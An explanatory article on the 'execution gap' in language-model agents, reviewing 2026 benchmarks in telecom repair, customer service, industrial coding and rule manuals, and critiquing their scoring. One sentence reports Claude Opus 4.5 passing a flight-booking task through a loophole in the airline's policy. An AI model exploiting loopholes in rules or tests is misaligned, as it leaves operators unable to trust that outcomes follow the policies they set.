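# The execution gap in language-model agents: why a correct diagnosis is often not followed by a correct procedure

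## The tasks compared and how they are scored

The execution gap is the difference between a language model's score on understanding or diagnosing a case and its score on producing or carrying out the procedure for the same kind of case. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. Several benchmarks published in 2026 report a wide gap. *TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that all eight models tested scored above 92% at recognising what a request was for, while the highest score for writing the steps of a repair was 31%.

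A language model only produces text, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness, to act. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as the model and the harness together. The harness puts the goal and the available tools into a prompt, and the model replies with an action, such as a database query or a command to a machine. The harness runs the action and adds the result to the next prompt. This loop continues until the task is finished or the harness reaches its step limit. An agent's score therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. In many benchmark tasks, though, the model gets one prompt and returns one answer, and nobody runs the commands in it.

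### A fault ticket from complaint to repair

The table follows an invented ticket at a mobile network operator through five of the six stages in the telecom benchmark's workflow. The ticket reads, "No 5G around Harbour Street since six this morning. Cell HS-04 shows an out-of-service alarm. Please fix." The cause, which nobody has found yet, is that a circuit board in the base station has lost its clock signal.

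| Stage | What the model receives | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition | The ticket and a list of eight request types | `fault repair` |
| Entity extraction | The ticket | `{"cell": "HS-04", "place": "Harbour Street", "time": "since 06:00"}` |
| Root cause diagnosis | Alarms and performance readings for the cell | Board 3 has lost its clock signal |
| Tool choice | The diagnosis and a list of tools | `repair_clock(board=3)` |
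| Repair procedure | The diagnosis and the same list of tools | 1. `repair_clock(board=3)`; 2. `check_alarm(wait=5min)`; 3. `notify_engineer`, if the alarm persists |

Intent recognition and entity extraction are interface tasks, which turn a person's words into a label or a set of fields. Root cause diagnosis is a diagnostic task, in which the agent must identify what is wrong or why. Writing the repair is a procedural task, whose answer is an ordered set of steps or the result of carrying them out. Tool choice is harder to classify. Making a single call with one parameter is close to filling in a field, but producing a whole sequence of calls is a procedural task, even if a benchmark labels it tool choice.

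A model can score lower on the repair than on the diagnosis even if acting is not the harder ability, because the answers also differ in form. With eight request types, a random guess at the intent is right one time in eight. The telecom benchmark lists 23 tools, so there are 23 × 23 × 23 = 12,167 ways to pick three steps in order, with repeats allowed and before any parameters are chosen. Although models do not guess at random, one that half-understands a case can still pick the right label quite often, while hardly ever producing the right procedure.

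The repair also requires more decisions in one answer. The model has to pick each tool, set its parameters, order the steps and decide when to stop. Under a strict scoring rule, one wrong decision makes the whole answer fail.

The ticket has one correct intent but more than one sensible repair. An engineer might check whether the alarm has cleared by itself before touching the clock, and would then fail a benchmark that stores a single reference answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) avoid this problem in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* by storing a set of correct actions for each situation. In their simulated environments, the set contains the first action of every shortest plan that the agent could work out from what it has seen. One example, from a simulated household, has 31 possible actions. Such an answer key is feasible when a computer can search all the plans, but much harder to build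 for a real base station.

### How graders score a procedure

Suppose a model answers the Harbour Street ticket with three steps: check the alarm, repair the clock on board 3, and check the alarm again. It has added a check at the start and left out the call to an engineer.

This scores zero under exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer equals the reference answer. Exact match takes little compute, gives repeatable results, and suits labels and fields well. But it rejects valid answers that do not fit the expected pattern, a weakness that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists for code-based checks in general.

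Partial credit counts the correct parts of an answer that is not wholly correct, but someone has to decide what counts as a part. The model's answer contains two of the three reference steps, so it scores 67% if steps count in any position. It scores 0% if the answers are compared position by position, because the extra check shifts every later step out of position.

Scoring whole tasks can rank models differently from scoring subgoals. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of computer use, has 305 tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals each, and a model must complete the earlier subgoals before it can attempt the later ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol completed every feasible subgoal in 74.8% of the tasks and completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was slightly ahead on whole tasks, at 75.7%, but well behind on subgoals, at 85.6%. Judging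 from these figures alone, the likely reason is that GPT-5.6-Sol tends to miss only a subgoal or two in the tasks it fails, while Claude Opus 5 leaves more of the task undone.

A grader can also ignore the steps and inspect the system afterwards. The repair passes if the cell on Harbour Street is back in service. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run by announcing that it has booked a flight, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. Scoring by the resulting state accepts every procedure that works, but it needs a live or simulated system to run the procedure on, and its accuracy depends on how success is defined. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking test as written because it solved the problem through a loophole in the airline's policy, although the customer got a better result than the test's designers had planned for. State scoring can also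 be too generous. The invented answer above would pass if the clock repair worked on the day of the test, and nobody would notice that the answer makes no provision for the repair failing.

The remaining option is to use a second model as a judge. The prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) is typical. It gives the judge the instruction and the record of the agent's actions, and asks for an analysis followed by a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. A judge can read free text and accept an unusual but sound repair, but it can also give different verdicts on the same answer, so its users need to check it against people. Wang and colleagues, whose figures above come from a model judge, made this check. Their best judge agreed with the human labels on whether an agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, close to a second human reviewer's 95.6%. It was much worse at telling whether a subgoal was possible, scoring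 61.9 against the reviewer's 91.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. That weakness matters because many procedures include knowing when to give up and call an engineer.

### What "execution" can mean

The word covers at least three abilities, and authors do not use it in the same way.

One kind of task is writing a plan, such as the repair procedure in the table. The model produces text and is scored on that text. The telecom benchmark classes writing the repair procedure as procedural execution.

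Another kind of task is carrying out a plan that somebody else has supplied. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) reserves the word "execution" for this, and calls deciding on the steps and their order "planning". By its definitions, the telecom repair task tests planning, not execution, so a low score on it is not evidence about how well a model follows instructions. To test execution alone, the paper gives the model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. The words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to execute. Step accuracy measures whether each update is correct given the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Task accuracy measures whether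 the model has made no mistakes so far. A model whose only mistake in a hundred turns is on the third has nearly perfect step accuracy but fails the task.

In the last task, the model chooses its next action in a loop, with no written plan to follow. Li and colleagues test this by freezing an agent in the middle of a task and asking what it should do next. They separately ask factual questions about the same moment, such as whether the last action succeeded or what the agent is carrying. The model has to work out its current situation as well as what to do, but it only has to choose one step at a time.

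A working agent may need all three, and the final outcome does not show which one failed. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures plan quality (whether the plan suits the task) separately from plan adherence (whether the agent's actions complete the steps of the plan). It compares agents that react to each observation with agents that write a plan first and then act in the same way. On simulated household tasks, the three models tested carried out all the steps of their own plans in order in only 21.5% to 27.4% of runs, even though the checker allowed extra actions between steps. In the other runs, a low success rate is weak evidence of how good the plans were.

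### The knowing-doing gap and the compositionality gap

Two older terms describe something close to the execution gap, and it is easy to confuse them with it.

The knowing-doing gap is a model's failure to act on information or a strategy that it can state correctly. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model that writes a correct algorithm for a problem but makes mistakes when it tries to follow it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measures both knowing and doing in a game of repeated choices with uncertain rewards. The model uses a standard formula to compute a value for every option, favouring those that have given high rewards or that it has seldom tried. The paper counts the model as knowing what to do if its written reasoning gives the highest value to the right option, and as doing it if the model then picks that option.

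To show a knowing-doing gap, researchers need evidence that a model stated the right thing and did another on the same ticket, whereas an execution gap requires only two averages. If a model scores 70% on diagnosis and 20% on repair, it may or may not have understood the tickets it failed to repair. Even evidence from a single case can mislead. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of agents on long-running decisions, objects to comparing an agent with an ideal player who sees hidden facts, because the shortfall then includes both what the agent did not know and what it knew but did not act on. The fair comparison is with a player who has exactly the same information as the agent.

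The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers every sub-question correctly. Press and colleagues named it in 2022, after testing OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions that needed two facts in succession. For example, a model may correctly answer that the ruin Taq-i Kisra is in Iraq and that the capital of Iraq is Baghdad, but fail to name the capital of the country where Taq-i Kisra stands.

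Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test with later models and a wider range of tasks. They found a gap of 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation (one trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers). For DeepSeek, the gap was 41% without such reasoning and 31% with it. All these answers are a word or a number, so the models failed to combine two pieces of knowledge they had, even without a long procedure to carry out. The same failure could well contribute to an execution gap. A model might be able to state that board 3 has lost its clock, which tool repairs clocks, and when to call an engineer, but still not combine these into a repair.

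### Proposed explanations

There are four proposed explanations for the execution gap, and more than one can be true. The first is that the gap is largely due to strict scoring, which gives a nearly correct procedure the same zero as a useless one. The second is that errors accumulate, so a model that is reliable at each step becomes unreliable over many steps. The third is that the model has the information it needs, and can even state it, but does not use it when choosing what to do. The fourth is that the model lacked manuals, tools or feedback that an engineer would have had.

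## The telecom benchmark that reported the gap

Researchers at ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment, published TeleCom-Bench in May 2026. It has 22,678 questions in twelve sets. Six of the sets, with 17,442 questions, test what a model knows about telecommunications, from general theory and the 3GPP standards for mobile networks to the manuals of particular products. The other 5,236 questions test whether a model can apply such knowledge to the daily work of running a network. The execution gap appears in these questions.

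### Where the applied questions come from

Xiao and colleagues ran specialised agents on real problems in commercial networks, such as overloaded cells and equipment faults, and recorded each agent's inputs, reasoning and actions. They then split each record into pieces, one for each stage of the work. An early piece might pair an engineer's request with its correct label, while a late one might pair a diagnosed fault with the steps that fixed it.

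The researchers also carried out the agents' changes on the live network and compared measures such as users' data rates before and after. They kept a record only if performance improved by a statistically significant amount and no alarm for degraded performance went off. Senior engineers then reviewed these records and corrected flaws in the reasoning. The paper describes the live check in terms of optimisation, where a change should raise performance. It does not explain how the check worked for repairs, where the aim is to return to normal.

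These precautions are a good reason to believe that the reference answers work, but not that other answers fail, because each reference records what one agent did on one occasion.

The Harbour Street ticket skipped only event verification, the stage in which the model checks network data to confirm that a reported problem is real. The benchmark has 2,174 questions for intent recognition, 983 questions each for diagnosis and solution generation, 585 for tool invocation, 365 for entity extraction and 146 for event verification.

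### The models and the majority vote

The panel consists of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the larger Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5, xAI's Grok 4.1, Zhipu's GLM-4.7, ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2. It includes no model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and it leaves out ZTE's own telecom model, Nebula, which *ZTE's Nebula Telecom Large Model* (Zheng, Wang and Fan, 2025) presents as part of the company's effort to automate networks. A score for Nebula would have been useful, because Xiao and colleagues conclude that general models need specialised training in telecom procedures. The paper also reports no scores for human engineers.

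All eight models ran in reasoning mode and answered every question three times, at a setting that lets answers vary between attempts. The majority answer counted. Majority voting works well for labels, since three picks from a short list will often agree. But three attempts at writing a procedure can easily all differ, and the paper gives no rule for that case.

The missing rule for ties could matter. Suppose a model makes three independent attempts at each ticket, each attempt has a 30% chance of producing the correct repair, and no two wrong answers are the same. The correct repair then wins the vote on about 22% of tickets and ties with two different wrong answers on another 44%. The model would score about 22% if the grader counts those ties as failures, and about 36% if the grader picks one of the three answers at random.

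### The results and the authors' reading

The table gives the percentage scores that Xiao and colleagues report for five of the six applied tasks. The last column is the diagnosis score minus the solution score.

| Model | Intent recognition | Entity extraction | Tool invocation | Root cause diagnosis | Solution generation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 93.13 | 95.74 | 84.71 | 60.92 | 15.02 | 45.90 |
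| Qwen3-235B | 94.52 | 99.72 | 45.54 | 71.49 | 4.67 | 66.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.85 | 99.72 | 94.06 | 63.00 | 5.61 | 57.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 92.94 | 99.72 | 90.80 | 49.28 | 22.42 | 26.86 |
| Grok 4.1 | 93.85 | 99.72 | 93.20 | 48.60 | 14.58 | 34.02 |
| GLM-4.7 | 92.69 | 81.25 | 56.50 | 26.63 | 9.64 | 16.99 |
| Doubao-pro | 93.43 | 99.72 | 87.30 | 61.33 | 30.72 | 30.61 |
| Kimi K2 | 93.49 | 99.72 | 84.50 | 57.85 | 8.45 | 49.40 |

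Xiao and colleagues call the drop in the solution column a "universal Execution Wall" and the contrast between the diagnosis and solution columns the "Diagnosis-Action Paradox". They consider the interface tasks largely solved, and argue that the high scores there create a "reliability illusion" that disappears once the model has to act. They explain the paradox by arguing that models are good at linking symptoms to causes but lack "procedural synthesis", the ability to turn a known cause into a safe series of commands that a machine can run. In the abstract, they conclude that current models "function competently as diagnosticians but fail as field engineers". Even Doubao-pro, the best model at repairs, is far below the 95% that they say unsupervised use in a live network requires, though they cite no source for that threshold.

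All eight models scored lower on solutions than on diagnosis, and each scored at least 62 points lower on solutions than on intent recognition. The size of the gap between diagnosis and solutions is much less certain than its direction, and so is the paper's explanation for it.

### How wide the gap is

The abstract overstates how well the models did on tasks like solution generation. It reports performance of "approximately 30%", but that is the best model's score. The mean of the eight solution scores is 13.9%, and five of the models scored below 15%.

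The word "universal" overstates the result. In the body of the paper, Xiao and colleagues define the Execution Wall as a gap of more than 50 percentage points between diagnosis and solution generation. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 meet that definition. Kimi K2 just misses it, and the average gap is 41 points. The abstract instead compares solution generation with interface tasks, and all eight models show a gap of more than 50 points on that comparison. But this compares picking a label with writing a procedure, so it cannot show that models understand faults they are unable to repair.

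Measuring the gap in points also makes a model that diagnoses poorly look good. GLM-4.7 has the smallest gap on the panel because it diagnosed only 26.63% of cases correctly, so its score had little room to drop. Doubao-pro has the third-smallest gap because its repair score is better.

Across the eight models, skill at diagnosis hardly predicts skill at repair. The correlation between the two is −0.06, where 0 means no relationship, and Qwen3-235B, the best at diagnosis, came last in repair. If repair were simply a harder version of diagnosis, the models better at diagnosis should also tend to be better at repair. However, eight models are too few to establish that the abilities are separate.

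### Two kinds of diagnosis and two languages

The appendix breaks the diagnosis scores into two sets, Fault Agent and Single-Domain Alarm Analysis, and the solution generation scores into an English set and a Chinese set.

| Model | Diagnosis, Fault Agent | Diagnosis, Single-Domain Alarm Analysis | Solutions, English | Solutions, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 60.00 | 61.83 | 13.90 | 16.14 |
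| Qwen3-235B | 99.52 | 43.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.86 | 43.13 | 9.42 | 1.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 59.80 | 38.76 | 0.45 | 44.39 |
| Grok 4.1 | 62.93 | 34.26 | 9.87 | 19.28 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.71 | 32.55 | 16.59 | 2.69 |
| Doubao-pro | 88.61 | 34.04 | 26.91 | 34.53 |
| Kimi K2 | 62.65 | 53.04 | 4.04 | 12.56 |

Each diagnosis score in the main results is the plain average of a model's scores on the two sets, which for some models are far apart. Qwen3-235B diagnosed 99.52% of the Fault Agent cases correctly but only 43.46% of the single-domain alarms. Doubao-pro fell from 88.61% to 34.04%. The average model scored 67% on Fault Agent and 43% on the alarms, so "competent diagnosticians" fairly describes several models on Fault Agent but few, if any, on the alarms. The paper does not explain why the alarms are so much harder.

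The size of the gap therefore depends on which sets are compared. Qwen3-235B's scores on Fault Agent and on either solution set differ by 99.52 points. But the gap disappears for Gemini 2.5 and Doubao-pro when single-domain alarm analysis is compared with writing repairs in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 scored 38.76% on the alarms and 44.39% on the repairs, and Doubao-pro's two scores are almost equal.

The paper does not indicate that the diagnosis and solution sets contain the same faults. The repair prompt also includes the root cause, so a model can attempt the repair without diagnosing the fault. Because the scores are averages over separate questions, they are not evidence of a knowing-doing gap.

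The differences between languages are even harder to explain as differences in ability. Gemini 2.5 scored almost a hundred times higher in Chinese than in English, while GLM-4.7 scored 16.59% in English and 2.69% in Chinese. A model that can plan a repair in one language should usually be able to plan it in the other if it reads both as well as these models do. A more likely cause is the form of the answers, such as how a model writes tool names or lays out its steps. The paper does not discuss the differences, and this explanation remains a guess without the models' full answers.

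### What the solution scores reveal about the marking

Each of the fourteen solution scores above zero equals a whole number divided by 223, written as a percentage and rounded to two decimals. Gemini 2.5's 0.45% is 1/223, for instance, and its 44.39% is 99/223. Doubao-pro's scores are 60/223 and 77/223. Fourteen percentages picked at random would almost never all fit this pattern, since only about one in 45 of the possible values does.

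Each language set probably has 223 tickets, and the grader probably marked every answer as entirely right or entirely wrong, since partial credit would normally have produced values in between. This is consistent with the rest of the paper, which classes solution generation as a structured task and prescribes exact match for structured tasks. The paper does not specify whether a matching answer must reproduce the parameters and waiting times or only the tools and their order.

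The paper lists 983 solution questions, but its two sets of 223 tickets add up to only 446. The published scores may cover fewer than half of the questions, or the listed total may be wrong.

A more serious problem is that Qwen3-235B scores 4.67% on solution generation in the main results but 0.00% in both languages in the appendix. The 4.67% figure also doesn't correspond to any whole number of tickets out of 446. Kimi K2 has a smaller discrepancy, with 8.45% in the main results and an average of 8.30% across the two languages in the appendix. For the other six models, the average of the two languages matches the main score.

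If the appendix is right, Qwen3-235B failed all 446 tickets, while Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model from the same family, solved 67. A complete failure looks more like a mismatch between the model's usual answer format and what the grader accepted, or a fault in the evaluation software, than an inability to plan any repair, though neither cause is certain. But Xiao and colleagues use Qwen3-235B, which fell from 71.49% to 4.67%, as their example when defining the Execution Wall. Without it, DeepSeek-V3.2 is the only model with a gap above 50 points. The remaining seven models have an average gap of 37 points, so the gap is smaller without the doubtful score but does not depend on it.

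The paper also contradicts its own results in smaller ways. It reports entity extraction scores above 95%, but GLM-4.7 scored 81.25%. It reports that all models stayed below 70% on telecom knowledge, but Grok 4.1 reached 70.97% on basic theory and Qwen3-32B reached 73.04% on wireless products. The main wireless score for Doubao-pro and Kimi K2 equals their score on one subset, while the other models' main score is the average of two. None of these inconsistencies directly affects the gap, but together they are a reason not to rely on small differences between models.

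Intent recognition scores also varied across the seven sets, which averaged about 93%. Nearly every model scored above 94% on most sets, but scores ranged from 75% to 87% on a set of requests about network coverage.

### High scores on another kind of procedure

The tool invocation results fit poorly with the claim that models lack procedural synthesis. The task is procedural because the model has to produce the right sequence of tool calls with the right parameters. Xiao and colleagues describe it as a test of breaking a task into parts and choosing tools for them, and the appendix lists its only set as "Workflow Gen". Yet six of the eight models scored between 84% and 94%.

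DeepSeek-V3.2 is the clearest case, producing the correct workflow 94.06% of the time but the correct repair only 5.61% of the time. The first score would be very hard to explain if the model had no general ability to put steps together. The paper attributes the differences between models on this task to a mixture-of-experts design (one that uses only part of the network for each piece of text), but it does not discuss why models that build workflows so well fail to build repairs.

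The workflows may be shorter than the repairs, or the prompt may specify more of what the answer should contain. The paper includes no example of the task, so readers cannot tell. In either case, the difficulty would lie in something particular to the repair questions, not in procedures in general.

### The super cell alarm

The appendix prints a repair question with answers from seven models (all but Qwen3-32B). The alarm reads "Super cell CP out-of-service". A super cell is a group of radio cells that act as one because they share a single cell identity (Kifle, Wegmann and colleagues, 2014, *Super-Cell From Inner Sectors of Active Antenna System (AAS)*), so phones no longer meet a boundary between them. The benchmark paper does not define "CP".

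The prompt describes the model as an expert in fault repair and lists 23 tools with descriptions. It then gives the alarm and a note saying to run the `defragmentIQ` command to clear "IQ fragments". IQ data are the digital samples of a radio signal that travel between a base station's processing equipment and its radio units. The command's name suggests that it gathers together scattered pieces of the capacity reserved for these data, much like defragmenting the free space on an old hard disk.

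The model therefore does not need to find the cause of the fault or work out the remedy, since the note already names the command. It only has to find the matching tool and decide what to do before and after using it. The reference answer has three steps:

1. `IQ Fragment Cleanup`
2. `Alarm Recovery Check`
3. `Notify Human For Handling`

Xiao and colleagues present all seven answers as failures. Four are summarised below, with the number of reference steps each contains in the right order.

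| Steps in the model's answer | Reference steps in order |
|---|---|
| Clean up the fragments with the `defragmentIQNR` option; check the alarm | 2 of 3 |
| Check whether the alarm has already cleared; clean up the fragments | 1 of 3 |
| Watch the alarm for three minutes; clean up the fragments if it persists; watch for three more minutes | 2 of 3 |
| Read the alarm's details; clean up the fragments; check the alarm; read the details again; try the other cleanup option; check again; transfer to technical support | 3 of 3 |

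The three-step answer has the same form as the invented one for Harbour Street, except that it adds a check at the start and omits the call to an engineer at the end. The seven-step answer contains everything in the reference if a transfer to technical support counts as notifying a human. It probably should, because the description of the `Notify Human For Handling` tool lists contacting technical support as a use. The answer fails an exact comparison because it has extra steps, including a second attempt at the cleanup.

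Some of the differences matter. Three of the four answers include no steps for a failed cleanup, and one never checks whether the cleanup worked. An operator who ran such a procedure unattended could be left with a dead cell and nobody on the way to fix it. The two-step answer also uses a different cleanup option from the one in the note. That option is on the tool list, and its name suggests it is meant for 5G equipment (NR, or New Radio, is the 5G radio standard), but the paper does not indicate whether it would have cleared this fault.

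The paper's description of the failures is harder to accept. It says the models either ignored the tools and gave loose advice in ordinary language, or misused the tools and made up commands. But all four answers in the table use the cleanup tool and the reference's alarm check. Nobody ran any of them, so "non-executable" is a judgement about the text. An answer that applies the same cleanup as the reference should clear the alarm whenever the reference does.

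The answer that checks the alarm before cleaning up justifies this order by citing "requirement #8", under which a model should first check whether a reported alarm has already cleared, to avoid unnecessary work. The printed prompt contains no numbered requirements, so the full prompt was presumably longer. If the rule exists as described, the reference answer breaks it by starting with the cleanup, and the exact comparison penalised models for following their instructions. The model could have invented the rule, but at least one other answer starts with the same check.

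Xiao and colleagues conclude from this item that the failures come "not from a lack of information" but from an inability to turn knowledge into a workflow. The models did have the command and the tools, but most of their answers differ from the reference in conventions about whether to check before acting, how often to retry, and when to call a person. An engineer at the operator would know these from training or from a standard operating procedure (SOP), the organisation's written rules for which step to take in which case. A general model can follow them only if the prompt contains them, and the published part of the prompt does not.

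## The same pattern in customer service, industrial code and rule manuals

Five other benchmarks published in 2026 show related gaps on tasks involving customer service, industrial programming, rule manuals and blockchain transactions. Two give the model the kind of written rules that the telecom prompt seems to have lacked.

### Customer service with the rules in the prompt

*SAGE* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests 27 models as customer service agents in six kinds of business. The agent's prompt contains the company's standard operating procedure and the customer's account data. Another model plays the customer, who may be cooperative, mildly difficult or hostile.

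One of the six scenarios is about selling and changing phone plans. On each turn, the agent fills in four fields:

- whether the customer is enquiring, changing a plan or cancelling
- whether the customer seems likely to accept the recommended plan
- whether the customer mainly wants data or voice calls
- whether the customer is calm or discontented

The agent then lists the SOP stages it has gone through, picks an action and writes a reply. The three possible actions are to change the order, end the conversation politely, or transfer the customer to a person. Suppose a customer under contract wants a different plan and would owe a penalty. The SOP tells the agent to change the order if the customer is calm and transfer them if not.

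To grade a turn, three judge models fill in the same fields, and their majority label for each field becomes the reference. A program then applies the SOP to these labels and the account data to find the single correct action. The agent's classification score is the share of its fields that match the reference labels. Its action score is 1 if it picked the program's action and 0 otherwise. The table gives average percentages for all 27 models.

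| Scenario | Fields classified correctly | Correct action | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce refund | 88.0 | 29.5 | 58.5 |
| Airline refund | 72.5 | 29.4 | 43.1 |
| Online education | 80.2 | 43.0 | 37.2 |
| Logistics delivery | 66.9 | 32.3 | 34.6 |
| Telecom package | 65.9 | 58.7 | 7.2 |
| Property service | 64.0 | 57.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 72.9 | 41.7 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues call the difference an "Execution Gap". They conclude that, in complex procedures, models often classify a case correctly but then fail to work out what to do. The gap is widest for e-commerce refunds, which have the most complex SOP, and almost disappears in the two scenarios they describe as more standardised.

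The scoring would produce some gap even if models followed the SOP perfectly. Suppose a model fills in three fields, gets each one right 90% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently. It scores 90% on classification, but it starts with all three fields correct in only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of replies.

Whether this can explain the result for e-commerce refunds depends on how many fields the agent has to fill in. The models got 12% of the fields wrong. With four fields, at most 4 × 12 = 48% of replies could contain an error, so at least 52% would have every field right. Only 29.5% of replies had the right action, so at least 22% would have every field right but the wrong action, which is what Shi and colleagues claim happens. With five fields, that minimum falls to about 10%. With six or more, wrong fields could in principle account for the whole gap.

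The phone plan scenario shows the opposite effect. If mistakes were independent, models that averaged 65.9% accuracy over four fields would get all four right in only 19% of replies, yet they picked the correct action 58.7% of the time. Many routes through the SOP do not use every field. A customer who wants to change plans and has no contract gets the change, whatever the other three fields contain. A model can also misread the customer and still pick the right action, because there are only three.

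Some of the SOP's rules are odd. A customer who wants to cancel and owes no penalty gets the action for changing a plan, because there is no action for cancelling. A customer who asks about a plan and hesitates gets a polite goodbye. The agent must also pick one of the three actions on every turn, even early in a conversation, when a human would probably ask another question. A model that picks a different action may therefore have interpreted the customer correctly but followed common sense instead of the SOP. Testing whether a model follows these rules is still fair, since they are in the prompt.

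The benchmark also scores the stages a model lists, but it doesn't penalize extra ones. A model that lists every stage in the SOP gets full marks, so the score can't reliably show where models depart from the correct procedure.

Which action counts as correct also depends on the judges' labels. Shi and colleagues use three judges because they found that a single judge tends to favour answers from its own model family, but they report no check of the labels against human judgments. Their tables give action scores only as averages over all the models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Llama 3.1 8B, which failed to produce valid output 44% of the time. The size of the gap for the best models is therefore unclear.

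### Parts and wholes of industrial programs

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare how well models write the parts of a program with how well they write the whole in *IndustryCode*. They took 125 projects from code that professionals use in fields such as finance, manufacturing and aerospace, made them harder, and divided them into 579 sub-problems. In one project, the model must write a system to analyse trading strategies. The first function calculates moving averages of prices, the second turns them into trading signals, and the third tests the strategy.

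The model writes one function at a time. Each prompt contains a description of the whole project, the current sub-problem and the code the model has written so far. For most problems, the researchers run the code and check its output against known values. For the few where this is unsuitable, a model compares the code with a reference solution.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, solving 68.1% of the sub-problems and 42.5% of the main problems. All 21 models and model variants scored lower on main problems than on sub-problems. Zeng and colleagues also call this an "Execution Gap" and argue that models can carry out individual steps but struggle to combine them to reach the final goal.

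A complete program works only if all its parts do, though, and this alone would produce a gap. The test set has 499 sub-problems in 106 projects, or nearly five per project. If mistakes were independent, a model that solved 68% of sub-problems would get all five right only about 15% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 solved almost three times that share of main problems, probably because its mistakes cluster in the hardest projects. So the scores are not evidence that putting the parts together adds difficulty. A count of the projects in which every function passed its own test but the complete program failed would be better evidence, but the paper does not report one.

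The study is also a poor test of whether models understand a problem better than they can solve it, because both scores come from writing code. The benchmark already divides the problem into functions, so the model has little planning to do.

The causes of failure also do not fit the idea that models know what to do but cannot do it. Zeng and colleagues attribute 30.2% of the failures to misunderstanding the question, nearly as many as to syntax errors (32.8%). They attribute another 19.6% to hallucination, such as calling functions that do not exist, and only 8.4% to faulty reasoning.

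Turning on a reasoning mode raised some models' scores by an average of 4.7 points on sub-problems and 7.65 points on main problems. Other models did worse, writing needlessly complicated code or mixing their reasoning into the final program.

The overall scores need careful reading because they weight four programming languages equally. Stata, a statistics language, probably has only two projects in the test set, since every model solved either 0% or 50% of its main problems, but it counts for a quarter of the overall score. GPT-5.2 leads GPT-5.1 by 13.5 points on main problems, and 12.5 of those come from a single Stata project. The published percentages fit a test set of 63 Python, 25 C++, 16 MATLAB and two Stata projects, which matches the stated total of 106. On those counts, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42 projects, or 39.6% if every project counts equally.

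### Rule manuals with thousands of pages

In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) use rules that run to thousands of pages, which the model has to search. They tested only one model, GPT-5, on two tasks.

The first task is medical coding. Hospital coders turn the summary of a patient's stay into a list of diagnosis codes from ICD-10-CM, the American version of an international classification of diseases. The manual consists of a 1,304-page index, a 1,942-page list of codes and 120 pages of guidelines. Some codes require the coder to look for another. If an opioid caused a patient's constipation, for instance, the coder must add a code for the drug's adverse effect. The test has 1,000 real hospital stays with an average of 12.85 codes each.

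The second task is to work out the offence level in 200 American federal criminal cases. This is a number, up to 43 in these cases, that judges use together with the defendant's criminal history to find the recommended prison term. One defendant had taken part in a bank fraud, an identity theft and a marijuana business. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The fraud starts at level 7. The rules add 16 for the money lost, 2 for the number of victims, 2 for sophisticated methods and 3 for the defendant's role, which makes 30.
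2. The marijuana offence starts at 24. The rules add 2 for keeping premises for the drugs and 3 for the defendant's role, which makes 29.
3. Because the two results are so close, the rules take the higher one and add 2, which makes 32.
4. The defendant accepted responsibility, which takes off 3 and leaves 29.

The model must also exclude the identity theft from the calculation. If it left out the sophisticated methods, it would arrive at 28 and fail the case.

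Soni and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the manuals in four ways. In the first, the model answers from passages found by a single search. In the second, the model can search repeatedly. In the third, it browses the manuals with tools that open a particular index entry, code or section. The fourth uses the same tools but divides the work among several specialised workers, each handling one stage and passing on a short report.

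In the table, precision is the share of the model's codes that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct codes that the model found. The main diagnosis is the code that must be listed first. All figures are percentages except the last column, which gives the average error in offence levels.

| Access to the manuals | Coding, exact match | Precision | Recall | Main diagnosis | Sentencing, exact match | Average error |
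|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 1 | 52 | 33 | 42.7 | 7.5 | 2.87 |
| Repeated search | 1 | 59 | 37 | 45.7 | 11 | 2.80 |
| Browsing tools | 1 | 58.9 | 26.8 | 20 | 15.5 | 3.04 |
| Specialised workers | 0.7 | 59.9 | 27.4 | 50.1 | 14.5 | 2.34 |

GPT-5 scored 1% on exact match in medical coding, although more than half of the codes it gave were right. Exact match is very demanding here, since even a coder who got each of 13 codes right 95% of the time would produce a perfect list in only about half the cases. But GPT-5's partial scores were also poor. It missed at least 63% of the right codes and found the main diagnosis at most half the time.

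GPT-5 also gave too few codes. Its precision and recall imply about eight per case with repeated search and about six with the browsing tools, compared with almost 13 in the reference answers. The prompts may partly explain this, since both search set-ups include instructions to "prefer conservative omission over guessing" and to leave out any code whose support is unclear. This caution may be sensible in a hospital, but it makes an exact match less likely.

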